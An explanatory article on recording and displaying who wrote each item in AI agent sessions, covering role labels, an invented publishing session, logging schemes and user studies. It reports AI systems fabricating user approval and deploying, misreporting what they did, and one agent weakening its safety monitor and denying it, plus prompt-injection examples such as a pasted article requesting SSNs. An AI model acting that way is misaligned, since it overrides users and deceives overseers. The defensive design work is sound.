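# Showing human overseers who wrote what in an AI agent session

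## Who writes the content of an agent session

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task using software tools. It can read files, run commands, search the web or send messages, and it chooses each step based on what the last one returned. A session is one run of the agent, from the user's first request to the final answer. The overseer is the person who watches the run, approves its actions or reviews it afterwards. This may be the user or someone else, such as a security reviewer.

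The overseer reads a trace, the displayed record of the agent's steps, reasoning, tool calls and results. An author is the person, model, program or outside source that produced a piece of content. A trace may contain words from ten or more authors, although it usually looks like a conversation between two parties. Only a few of these authors have the right to give the agent orders. Provenance is the record of who or what produced an item and which earlier items it came from. A provenance cue is anything on screen that shows the overseer an item's author, such as a label, a colour or a position.

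### How an agent works

A language model by itself can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, passes messages to the model, turns its text into action by running tools, and draws the interface. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, uses "harness" in this sense, and Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, applies the term to OpenAI's Codex CLI as well.

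The model and the harness work in a loop. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or open a file. The harness checks the request against its permission settings, runs the tool and adds the result, as text, to the end of the session's history. It then sends the history back to the model, which outputs either another tool call or a plain reply. A plain reply ends the loop. A University of Virginia course page on Claude Code shows this loop in a few lines of pseudocode.

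Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows one small task. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first calls the test command, and the harness returns three failures. The model then reads the file and its tests. Next it edits the file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Finally, it reports the fix in a text-only reply. The user wrote one sentence of this session. A test program produced the list of failures, earlier programmers wrote most of the code that the model read, and the model wrote the edit and the final claim of success.

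All of this reaches the model as one long text, so the harness marks each stretch with a role label. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The application sets the label, not the model, so the harness has some information about where each item came from when it arrives.

Five labels are too few to distinguish ten authors, and some cover more than their names suggest. OpenAI's user role covers what end users type, but it is also "a catch-all" for other data that the model is meant to receive. A developer may also submit "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the message type called UserMessage carries both what a person types during a run and the results of tools. When a permission check refuses a tool call, the model receives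 the refusal as that tool's result, so a person's refusal can look like program output. An interface that shows these labels as author names will attribute words to people who didn't write them.

### The authors and their authority

Authority here means the right to give the agent instructions that it should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which each instruction has a level and the higher level wins a conflict. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its models, gives authority to instructions from a principal, meaning Anthropic, the operator (whoever builds a product on the model) or the user, and treats instructions from anywhere else as information. The two schemes agree on the authority of nearly every author below. The last column reflects what the two companies document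 about their own products, and other products may differ.

| Author | Authority it should carry | Usual treatment on screen |
|---|---|---|
| User | Directs the agent, within limits that the developer and the model's maker set | Shown |
| Developer of the application | Above the user's | Hidden |
| Model, in its reply | None | Shown |
| Model, in its reasoning | None | Shown, summarised or hidden |
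| Second model that summarises the reasoning | None | Shown in place of the reasoning |
| Tool | None | Shown in some products |
| Third party whose text a tool fetched | None, unless a principal delegates some | Merged with the tool's output |
| Subagent | None over the agent that started it | Final report merged with tool results |
| Harness | That of the person or company whose text it delivers | Often hidden, or merged with user messages |
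| Saved memory, or a summary of earlier turns | No more than the source it repeats | Merged into the model's input |
| Automated approver | What a person's settings or policy grant it | Often visible only as the absence of a prompt |

Even a user's message can contain text that someone else wrote. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line asks the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. The whole message is labelled as the user's, but OpenAI wants the model to draft the summary and ask whether the user really meant the last line. The user often cannot see the developer's instructions, so Anthropic asks its models not to imply that the user wrote them.

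The model's own replies rank at the bottom of OpenAI's scale of authority, level with tool output. If the model wrote "I have permission to publish" twenty steps ago, that sentence does not give it permission now. Reasoning has no more authority than replies, and products display it differently. Claude Code can show it in grey italics. OpenAI withholds some models' reasoning, except potentially as a summary, partly because it may contain content that breaks the company's rules and partly for competitive reasons. When a second model writes the summary, the overseer reads one model's account of another's reasoning, usually with nothing on screen to distinguish the two.

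A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task and report back. Anthropic treats the main agent as the subagent's operator or user, so the main agent's instructions have authority over the subagent, but the subagent's report is only information to the main agent. The main agent receives the subagent's final response as a tool result, without the steps that led to it.

The harness also adds text to a session. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code describes "system reminders", messages that the harness inserts as a session runs, for example when a file changes on disk. In a logged request, they may appear inside a user message even though the user never sent them. The same channel carries the user's standing instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md. Both kinds of text have the same wrapper, so an overseer cannot tell from the wrapper alone whether a person wrote the text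 with full user authority or software generated it as a notice.

Memory makes it harder over time to tell who wrote what. Besides the user's CLAUDE.md, Claude Code keeps notes that the model writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences, and it loads the start of their index into every session. A preference in these notes is the model's paraphrase of something a user once wrote. Compaction has a similar effect within a single session. When the history nears the model's context limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions the user gave only in conversation may be lost. The toolkit emits a marker at the point of compaction, which an interface could display. ChatGPT instead trims long conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

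Automated approvers are the newest authors on the list and the easiest to overlook. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place, and recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in that mode. Most actions then run without a permission prompt, so a reviewer who sees that a command ran cannot conclude that a person agreed to it. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a more explicit arrangement for proposed code changes, in which a policy file in the repository sets how many people must approve a change to a given path and where Claude may approve. The approver's authority then comes from whoever controls the file, so an accurate display would name the policy as well as the approver.

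### An invented session

In the following invented session, a user at a small magazine has an agent that can edit files, start subagents and deploy pages to the magazine's website.

1. The user asks the agent to proofread an article about a harbour and not to publish it. The instruction has a clear author, who has every right to give it.
2. The main agent corrects the spelling and starts a subagent to check the article's twelve links. In Claude Code a subagent begins with a fresh conversation and does not see its parent's turns. The main agent passes on the list of links and leaves out the ban on publishing, so the subagent has no way to know that publication is a sensitive subject.
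3. The subagent opens one of the linked pages, a port authority's notice about a dredging survey. Near the bottom stand the words "approved for publishing". A clerk wrote them, about the survey. The harness delivers the page as tool output, under the name of the tool that fetched it, and the clerk has already dropped out of the label. The surrounding text still makes the meaning plain.
4. The subagent writes its report: "All 12 links work. Publication approved." The phrase now has a new author. The report omits the page, the clerk and the survey, which were the only clues to what the approval concerned.
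5. The report returns to the main agent as a tool result, and the page stays behind in the subagent's conversation. The main agent's history now contains the user's ban and, after it, a line that could pass for permission to ignore it.
6. The main agent sends an approval request, the message that asks the overseer to allow or refuse a specific action: "Proofreading is complete and publication has been approved. Deploy the article?" The sentence does not name an approver. The overseer may well suppose that an editor signed the article off, or that the user had a change of mind.

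The misattribution in this session happened without anyone lying or attacking the session. An attacker could cause the same result by planting the phrase on a page. That would be a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that an agent reads. Real agents have also attributed words to the wrong author.

If followed, the existing rules would prevent the mistake. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction can replace the user's ban only if it comes from the same level or a higher one, and a tool result has no authority. OpenAI also requires subagents to work under the same agreed scope as the agent that started them, which should have carried the ban into step 2. Under Anthropic's rules, the report is only information. But these rules govern the model's behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect its own. When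 the model gets it wrong, only the overseer is left to catch the mistake, and the request in step 6 includes nothing the overseer could use to verify it.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, makes that worse. For example, an overseer might allow the deployment because the request mentions an approval, without scrolling up to check the user's first message.

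Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt that a person sees repeatedly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* warns that several confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to confirm every request automatically.

### Authorship, truth and authority

An accurate record of who wrote each item would have given the overseer a good reason to refuse at step 6. But it would not have shown whether each item was true or whether its author had any right to direct the agent.

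Even if the interface had correctly labelled the report as a subagent's work, the claim that all twelve links work could still be false. For instance, one address might now lead to an advertising page that loads without an error. Or suppose the linked page had been the magazine's own editorial calendar, and the editor really had approved the article. The line would then be true, but it would not authorize a deployment that the user had forbidden. The agent could reasonably report the line to the user and ask how to proceed. The user does have the authority to order publication, even of an article full of errors.

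Anthropic's guidance to its models separates reliability from authority. Models may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool and should be sceptical of a low-quality website, but they should treat instructions inside either one as information. Designers can make the same separation on screen. An overseer may read a green tick beside a source's name as "genuine", "correct" and "permitted", when the harness may have verified only that the source is genuine.

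A principal can also delegate authority. A user who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's own instruction files, and OpenAI's rules allow for that. The rules also include a case where delegation goes wrong. A user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki page, but an attacker has changed the page to call for disabling two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask for confirmation. The user delegated authority to the page because they trusted the people who normally write it, but a label reading "company wiki" would not show that an attacker had changed it.

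## Recording who wrote each item

An interface can show an item's author only if the harness has recorded one. Recording the channel through which the text arrived, such as the user's input box, a model's response, a tool's output or a file on disk, is safer than relying on the model's report of who wrote it or inferring the author from the wording. Both of those methods have failed in documented cases. The harness runs the channels itself, so it can identify the channel without relying on anyone's claim about where the text came from.

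### The model's account

In January 2026 the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview an article he was writing and list its five worst errors. He had been running his agents for months with permission prompts switched off. Claude found five real typos, then generated the message "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", treated this as Dwyer's reply, and published the draft with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the typos and published again. Dwyer describes the episode in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026).

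His second example did less damage. Claude had searched for cheap flights and asked whether to run the search again for some missing routes. It then answered its own question with "That's enough, thanks!" and went on in the voice of a customer, commenting on the Johannesburg prices and promising to check the other routes by hand.

*Claude mixes up who said what*, a follow-up post by Dwyer (2026), collects similar reports from other people. One user's Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI processor, and then attributed the instruction to the user. Another user's Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as the user's approval.

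Dwyer first blamed the harness, which he thought was labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages. That would explain why the model so confidently attributed them to the user. After the post spread, readers told him of similar confusion in other interfaces and with other models, including on ChatGPT's website. He added an update with these doubts about the harness explanation, noting that the problem seems to appear as a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The evidence in the posts consists of screenshots and a transcript from users, and it does not establish the cause.

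The cause matters to a designer because it determines which records would have been correct. If the model lost track of who was speaking, the harness's own log would still show that Dwyer hadn't typed the message, and displaying that log in the interface could have settled the argument. But if the harness attached the wrong label, a log copied from the labels would contain the same error, and anyone who checked it would conclude that Dwyer had asked for the deployment. A record made at the input box, before the harness adds any role label, would be correct in both cases.

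Harness faults can also remove the information a model would need to explain its actions. In an April 2026 postmortem, Anthropic described a bug in Claude Code that kept dropping the model's earlier reasoning from its input, so Claude continued working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. Testing missed the bug partly because a separate change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Nothing connects this bug to Dwyer's cases, but it is a good reason to keep the record outside the model's context. Models can also give false accounts of their own actions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that weakened an internal safety monitor and then denied doing so.

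### Style and role labels

Wording is no better as evidence of who wrote an item. Claude's message about the flights contained small talk and plans like a real traveller's, so a reader judging by style would have attributed it to Dwyer.

Models may have the same difficulty internally. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's internal representation of who is speaking follows the role label or the style of the text. It used probes, small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). A probe trained on ordinary conversations would be hard to interpret because label and style go together there. Text labelled as the user's tends to look like questions, and text labelled as reasoning tends to look like analysis, so the probe might learn the style but appear to have learned the label.

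The researchers therefore took ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in five role labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They used 1,250 sequences of text for each model. The words were identical under every label, so the probe could tell the roles apart only by the label's effect on the model's internal state. For any token, the trained probe gives a probability for each role.

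The researchers then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening, processed by gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The conversation included the user's questions and the model's reasoning and replies. The researchers changed only the labels.

- With the correct labels, the reasoning passages registered as reasoning at 85% on average, against 3% for the user's text and 5% for the replies.
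- With no labels at all, the reasoning passages still registered as reasoning at 83%.
- With user labels around the whole conversation, they registered as reasoning at 85% and as user text at only 2%.

A check on four open models gave a similar result. The researchers took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. The probes' scores for those messages were still 76–88% for user text and no more than 20% for tool output.

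These experiments measured internal states in models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may differ. Nobody asked the models to name the author of a passage. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Owain Mogford reports repeating the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b and getting results in the same direction but of a different size. Mogford could not establish whether the feature that the probes detect drives the model's behaviour. One of the paper's authors replied that the probes measure an effect of the model's internal representation of roles, not its cause. The experiments therefore do not explain what happened to Dwyer, who was also using a different company's model. They are still a reason not to have a model sort a trace by author, since the model might sort by wording instead.

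Role labels are better evidence of authorship than style, but neither proves it. Anthropic's *Messages examples*, a guide for developers, permits "assistant" turns that the model never generated, and OpenAI also permits them.

The set of labels also changes over time. Anthropic used to offer a separate field for the system prompt but no system role for messages within a conversation. It added that role on 28 May 2026, according to its release notes, *Claude Platform* (2026). A developer can now insert an instruction partway through a session, and the model treats it as a system instruction "rather than as ordinary user text", according to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*. This gives harness messages a more accurate label. At launch, though, the feature worked with only one model and was missing from several cloud platforms, so the same notice could carry different labels in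 different sessions. A log can keep the role label as a record of how the harness delivered the text, but it should store the author separately.

### What to record

An item is a stretch of content that arrived through one channel at one time. As each item arrives, the harness gives it an identifier and writes a record with seven fields:

- author: who or what produced the content, as precisely as the channel allows
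- channel: the route by which it reached the harness, such as "input box" or "web fetch" with the page's address
- time: the moment of arrival, by the harness's clock
- parent item: the item that prompted this one, such as the tool call behind a tool result
- source items: the earlier items whose content this one may contain
- content digest: a short fingerprint of the exact content
- authority: what the author had the right to order at that moment, and who or what gave that right

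The harness should record who wrote each item before adding it to the model's history. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a design that applies the same principle to tools and outside services. The design's records show each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent".

The channel limits how much the harness can determine about the author. An input box on a logged-in account shows that somebody using that account submitted the text. A web fetch identifies the site that served a page but usually not who wrote it, so the harness should record the site and "writer unknown". If the form requires a named author, that field will probably end up containing the tool's name, because it is the only name always available.

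An item's parent is easy to confuse with its source. When a user asks for a weather forecast, the request is the forecast's parent, but the information comes from the forecasting service's data, which are its source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, also distinguishes influence from support. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and so can a false note in memory. The harness can automatically record that one item influenced another, or at least could have, but somebody has to read the source to decide whether it supports the claim.

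The digest comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns content of any length into a short string. Changing even one letter gives a different string, so a reviewer can recompute the digest later to check whether the text is still the same. Digests also help protect privacy, since prompts and tool results often contain personal or confidential material. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that records refer to tool outputs by hash, with the content stored elsewhere under tighter access. Hashing does little to protect very short content, because anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and compare the results. Adding a secret random value to the content before hashing prevents such guessing. The same digest can later tie an overseer's approval to one exact action.

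A digest does not protect against someone who can rewrite both the content and the record. The log should therefore allow new entries but no changes to old ones, and the agent should be unable to write to it. Coding agents can often edit any file the user can, so a log under a separate system account or on another machine is safer than one in the project folder.

The authority field should come from the channel and the product's settings, never from the item's text. A web page that contains the sentence "the administrator authorises this" should get no extra authority from it. Authority can also change during a session, for example when a user allows the agent to send one email. The harness should record that permission as a new item, without changing earlier records, so that a reviewer can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

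### How existing schemes compare

No existing scheme that these sources describe has all seven fields, but two of them cover most of the list between them.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, which describes the history of data in terms of entities (the data), activities (what happened to them) and agents (the people or software responsible). PROV-AGENT adds categories for AI agents, the tools they run, calls to a model, prompts and responses. Programmers add a marker to the code of each tool and place a wrapper around the model. The software then records inputs and outputs as they pass through, without relying on the model to report them.

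Researchers mostly at Oak Ridge National Laboratory designed PROV-AGENT with a metal 3D printer in mind. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next one, and an AI agent picks a setting. Each decision feeds into later ones, so a single mistake can spread through the whole print. The paper gives five questions that people can answer from the records, including which prompt and response led to a surprising decision, and where a piece of bad data came from and what it affected. An overseer of the publishing session in the previous section would want to know where the word "approved" came from and what it affected. The preliminary evaluation uses a workflow that imitates the planned one. It shows that the queries are possible but doesn't test whether they help people find errors faster.

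In one of Kühlewind and Birkholz's examples of delegation, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the user cannot find out which of the three agents was at fault. Their draft proposes four types of record: interactions with people or between agents, actions, delegations, and changes in authorization. A sample action record lists the agent that acted, the user it acted for, the chain of delegation between them, the preceding record, and the permission in force with its expiry time.

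| Field | Souza and colleagues | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The AI agent, person or organisation responsible | The actor, plus the party it acts for |
| Channel | The tool run or model call that produced the item | The boundary where the action took effect |
| Time | Optional measurements such as response time | Timestamp |
| Parent item | Link from a tool run to the model calls that informed it | Identifier of the preceding record |
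| Source items | Links to recorded inputs | No separate field in the sample records |
| Content digest | None | Recommended in place of tool outputs |
| Authority | None | Scope, expiry and chain of delegation |

A designer could take the source links from PROV-AGENT and the authority fields from the draft, but both need some adaptation for a live interface. PROV-AGENT treats a prompt as one object, but an agent's prompt may contain words from most of the authors in the session. The draft is for auditors who reconstruct events afterwards, and it excludes real-time use from its scope. It is an early proposal by two individuals and expires in March 2027 unless they renew it. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, lists a working group on the subject as forming.

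The draft does offer a way to detect a fault in the harness itself, the possibility that Dwyer first raised. The user's side, the agent and each outside service keep their own records, which share an identifier. If the harness's log shows that a user approved a payment but the user's device has no record of it, the mismatch points to a fault. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

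Wang and colleagues offer terms for judging a log, but not a format for one. The terms include "provenance origin", meaning how a record came about, and "trace assurance", meaning how well the record is protected from later changes. In their survey of 71 works, they found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering, and no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain of provenance. They selected the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so other work may exist. Provenance origin is worth recording in any log, because a source link that the harness observed is much stronger evidence than one that the model generated when prompted.

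### Summaries and other derived items

A summary has an author of its own, the model or person that wrote it. It also depends on everything its author read. The record can represent both facts with a simple inheritance rule:

1. The author field names whoever wrote the summary.
2. The source field lists every item that the writer had available, and through those items the summary inherits their sources as well.
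3. The summary can carry no more authority than the least authoritative of its sources.

Suppose a model summarizes 39 of the user's messages and one web page. The summary may reword a sentence from the page as if the user had said it. Nobody can rule that out from the record, so the whole summary gets no authority, just like the page. A summary of the user's messages alone can carry up to the user's authority, although it is still a paraphrase.

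The rule covers content that an item repeats. Explicitly granted authority, such as a main agent's authority over its subagent, belongs in a separate delegation entry that states who granted it and its limits.

The harness can fill in the source field without help from the model, because it sends the items itself. It does not need to store the full list each time. In an ordinary agent loop, each input is the previous input plus a few new items, so a record can refer to the earlier list and add the new identifiers.

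The resulting list of possible sources grows quickly. If an agent opens a web page at step 3 of a 200-step session and the page stays in the history, that page is a possible source for every later step. Under the rule, nothing the model writes after that has authority, and a warning based on the rule would appear almost everywhere.

The harness can narrow the list in several ways. It can search the sources for phrases that reappear in the summary, which finds quotations but misses paraphrases. It can give a subagent only the material it needs, so that the subagent's report has few possible sources. It can also ask the model to cite the items it used. These citations help a reader find the right passage, but the record should mark them as the model's own account. Wang and colleagues similarly use "candidate" links, which indicate that content may have passed from one item to another but do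 not establish support.

Applying the rule strictly also creates a problem for the user's own instructions. When a harness compacts a long history, the summary mixes the user's "do not publish" with tool results, so nothing in it, including the ban, carries the user's authority. The harness can avoid this by identifying the user's messages by channel, keeping them out of the summary, and putting them back word for word. If a ban survives only in a summary, the agent should still stop and look up the original, because the rule only prevents a summary from granting permission, and pausing needlessly does much less harm than publishing against the user's wishes.

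### Items with several authors

Many items mix text from different writers because the harness joined the pieces, as when Claude Code puts an automatic reminder inside a user message. The harness has the pieces before it joins them, so it can record them as separate items even if the model receives them as one message. A web tool may return its own status line followed by the text of a page. That output is harder to split from outside the tool, so tools should return the two parts in separate fields.

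Pasted text needs similar treatment. An input box can usually detect a paste, and the harness can then record that text as "pasted by the user, writer unknown". In OpenAI's example of the pasted article with a hidden request to search the user's email, this would separate the article from the user's request to summarise it. The method can mislabel text, since a user may retype someone else's passage or paste their own notes. A paste therefore doesn't prove that someone else wrote an unexpected instruction, but it is a reason to ask the user about it.

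Sometimes the model and the user both write parts of the same text. Say a model drafts an email, the user rewrites two sentences, and the user presses "send". The record of the final text should list both authors and give the draft as a source item. A separate item should record the decision to send, with the user as its author. A single author field for the whole event would either credit the user with words the model wrote or suggest that the model sent the email on its own initiative. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft addresses a related problem by using separate fields for the actor and the party it acts for.

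Files in a shared project may have dozens of authors. Version control software, which keeps the history of a project's files, can usually show who last changed each line. But it records the person who saved the change, and that person may have saved text an agent wrote. If the agent's harness also kept records, a reviewer can compare digests to check whether the text came from the agent. Otherwise the entry should list who saved the line and mark its writer as unknown.

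### The records of the publishing session

In the invented session, the words "approved for publishing" in a port authority's notice led to a request to deploy an article the user had said not to publish.

The harness would write the following records. The times and the shortened digests are invented, and the table leaves out tool calls, spelling corrections and the other eleven linked pages.

| Item | Author | Channel | Time | Parent | Sources | Digest | Authority |
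|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Proofread this, do not publish" | User | Input box | 10:00 | None | None | 7c1e | The user's |
| 2. Harbour article | Magazine staff, writer unknown | File read | 10:01 | 1 | None | b04d | None |
| 3. Task for the subagent, with twelve links | Main agent | Model output | 10:04 | 1 | 1, 2 | 52f9 | Directs the subagent, within item 1 |
| 4. Port authority's notice | Port authority's website, writer unknown | Web fetch by the subagent | 10:06 | 3 | None | e83a | None |
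| 5. "All 12 links work. Publication approved." | Subagent | Subagent's final response | 10:09 | 3 | 3, 4, eleven other pages | 19c6 | None |
| 6. Request to deploy | Main agent | Model output | 10:10 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | a5d2 | None |

When the harness passes the subagent's report to the main agent, it logs the delivery and creates no new item. The report's text and digest stay the same, and the subagent is still its author, even if its role label changes.

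An overseer who doubts the request can now trace it without relying on either agent's explanation. Item 6 lists item 5 among its sources, and item 5 lists item 4. By searching those sources for "approved", the overseer finds the port authority's notice, where the surrounding text makes clear that the approval was for a survey.

The harness can also check the request by looking for a message from the user that might have lifted the ban. Only item 1 has the user's authority, so the interface could state that the user has sent nothing since 10:00 and show the original message beside the request. Software can do this without interpreting the text of the session. A reader must still work out that "do not publish" forbids this particular deployment, unless the product also stores the ban as a setting that blocks the deployment tool.

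The records also show an earlier mistake in item 3, which has the user's request among its sources but omits the ban. A harness could prevent this by automatically attaching item 1 to every delegation, so that each subagent starts with the user's limits whether or not the main agent mentions them.

If the user decides to publish, the harness adds item 7. Its author is the user, its channel is the approval button, its parent is item 6, and its authority covers one deployment of this version of the article. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's format, this entry would list the old permissions, the new ones, and the user's approval as the trigger. If the model generated a "Please deploy" like the one Claude generated for Dwyer, the harness would log it as model output with no authority, and the deployment would still need item 7.

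## Labelling authors so that people notice and remember them

An accurate record of who wrote each item does little for an overseer who misses the label or later misremembers it. Memory research explains how people come to confuse sources, and experiments with writing tools, source links and media labels show which provenance cues change what people do. Participants in those experiments wrote stories and emails, checked summaries or judged news posts. None of them oversaw agents, so the recommendations below for agent interfaces are inferences from other tasks.

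### How people remember a source

Psychologists distinguish remembering something from remembering where it came from, which they call source memory. According to the leading theory, the source monitoring framework, people infer a memory's source from its qualities, such as how the thing looked or sounded, where and when they met it, what they felt and what mental work they did at the time. For example, someone who remembers a piece of news in a colleague's voice, with canteen noise in the background, concludes that the colleague mentioned it over lunch.

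If two sources leave similar memories, people rely on weaker clues, such as how familiar a statement feels. In an experiment by Landau and Marsh, people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences from the experimenter. They later attributed much of the material to the wrong source.

An agent's trace has few cues to help an overseer remember who wrote what. The agent's replies, a subagent's report and a summary of earlier turns may all be fluent prose in the same typeface and column. An overseer may remember reading that somebody approved publication and then assume it was the most likely person, perhaps the editor.

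Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested source memory in 184 people who had worked with a chatbot. Participants gave five ideas of a few words for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence developing each of the 40 ideas. They had the chatbot's help for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so some ideas had help at both stages, some at only the first or only the second, and some at neither.

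The participants did not know that a memory test would follow. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The table gives the share of correct answers estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

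| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The 37.7% is below the 50% that guessing would give. People who had written up the chatbot's idea in their own words usually remembered the idea as their own. One explanation, from the source monitoring framework, is that the effort of writing the sentence leaves a memory much like that of having the idea. People's confidence in this condition averaged 80 out of 100 and was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

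These error rates probably don't apply to overseers. Participants chose between only two possible sources, saw the sentences again but not the ideas, and had helped to make the material, whereas an overseer mostly reads what others wrote. But the result is relevant to users who work alongside an agent, for instance by rewriting its drafts. A reviewer who wants to know a week later who suggested a change should check the log before relying on the user's memory, even if the user sounds sure.

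Zindulka and colleagues suggest giving a person's own writing and the AI's writing different colours, animations or ways of interacting, so that the person's memories of the two differ too. The suggestion follows from the theory, but they did not test it in their experiment.

### Highlighting in writing tools

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) presents HaLLMark, a text editor that uses orange to highlight words pasted from GPT-4. Writers can also use green to mark passages that the model influenced. A pie chart shows how much of the text came from the model, and a timeline shows each prompt. Thirteen creative writers each spent 20 minutes on one short story in HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another in a plain editor with a chat window.

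The model's own words made up 13.7% of the stories written in the plain editor and 3.5% of those written in HaLLMark. The writers sent about as many prompts in both, so they still asked for text but left less of it unchanged. On a seven-point scale, they rated their comfort with publishing the story under their own name at 4.9 with HaLLMark and 3.4 without it. They also found HaLLMark more helpful for telling others how they had used AI (6.3 against 3.1).

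The display therefore changed behaviour as well as opinion. This change is hard to attribute to the colour alone, because one writer mentioned the running percentage and another watched both the highlighting and the pie chart. The writers also had a personal reason to care, since many creative writers dislike the idea of passing off a machine's prose as their own. An overseer has no such motive to reduce the amount of AI text in a trace. The study did not measure whether highlighting helps people find errors.

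*Beyond the Chat* (2023) did measure errors. Its 35 participants customised a travel agency's emails in an AI editor called InkSync, which the researchers had set up to suggest false information about half the time. Participants kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate edits without help, and 43.5% when InkSync warned them about edits that introduced new information and offered search queries for checking them.

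Participants then audited finished emails in a view that highlighted all of the AI's text, in yellow where it added information and in grey elsewhere. The warnings and the audit together stopped or caught 73% of the inaccurate edits. It is unclear how much the highlighting contributed, because the researchers had also told the auditors to check every AI-written passage, and the highlighting may have served mainly as a checklist. Each check took 44 seconds on average. At that rate, an overseer would need more than an hour to check a hundred items.

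### Links from a phrase to its source

A more precise cue links a generated phrase to its source passage. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tried this in *Traceable Text* with AI summaries of patients' medical notes. When a reader points at a phrase in the summary, the interface highlights the matching passage in the doctor's note beside it.

Twenty people answered deliberately tricky questions about such notes, with the links half of the time. For summaries containing real errors by GPT-4, the links raised the share of correct answers from 12.5% to 70%. For summaries that experts had verified, the share rose from 75% to 90%, which was not statistically significant in so small a group.

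GPT-4 wrote the summaries and then generated the links. Experts judged 129 of 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong, mostly because the summary was wrong. A faulty phrase could still help the reader, because it either had no link or led to a passage that contradicted it.

Links can also save time. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), 60 people looked for errors in summaries of data. They decided 20% faster and felt 5% more confident when they could point at a number to see where it came from. *HoT* (2025) reports that people checked answers faster when highlights linked the facts in them to the question's text. It also cites earlier research by Ramírez and colleagues in which low-quality highlights made people less accurate. A highlight draws attention away from the rest of the page, so a wrong one can do harm.

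People often don't use links when they have no need to check. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers. Some people saw answers with one or five citations, and in some cases the researchers had replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than real ones did. Participants checked a citation for only 193 (about 10%) of the 1,976 answers that had any.

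Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (*PaperTrail*, 2026) found the opposite effect on trust and still no change in behaviour. Their interface splits an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims, then shows which of the answer's claims have support and what the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with it and with ordinary source citations. They trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but changed its text no more than they did with ordinary citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and the effort of the task, and some participants found the screen cluttered.

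These results may differ because of the tasks. In the medical study, participants had to answer questions that a faulty summary would get wrong, while the other two groups could finish without opening a source. If so, links make checking easier for people who already have a reason to check, and an agent interface should put the links where the overseer has to decide something specific, such as whether to allow an action.

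The linked passages should also be short. In an eight-person study for *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), participants struggled with long passages, even when these contained nothing unnecessary. They also often went back to keyword search when the source passages were missing or inadequate.

### Labels on AI-made and authenticated media

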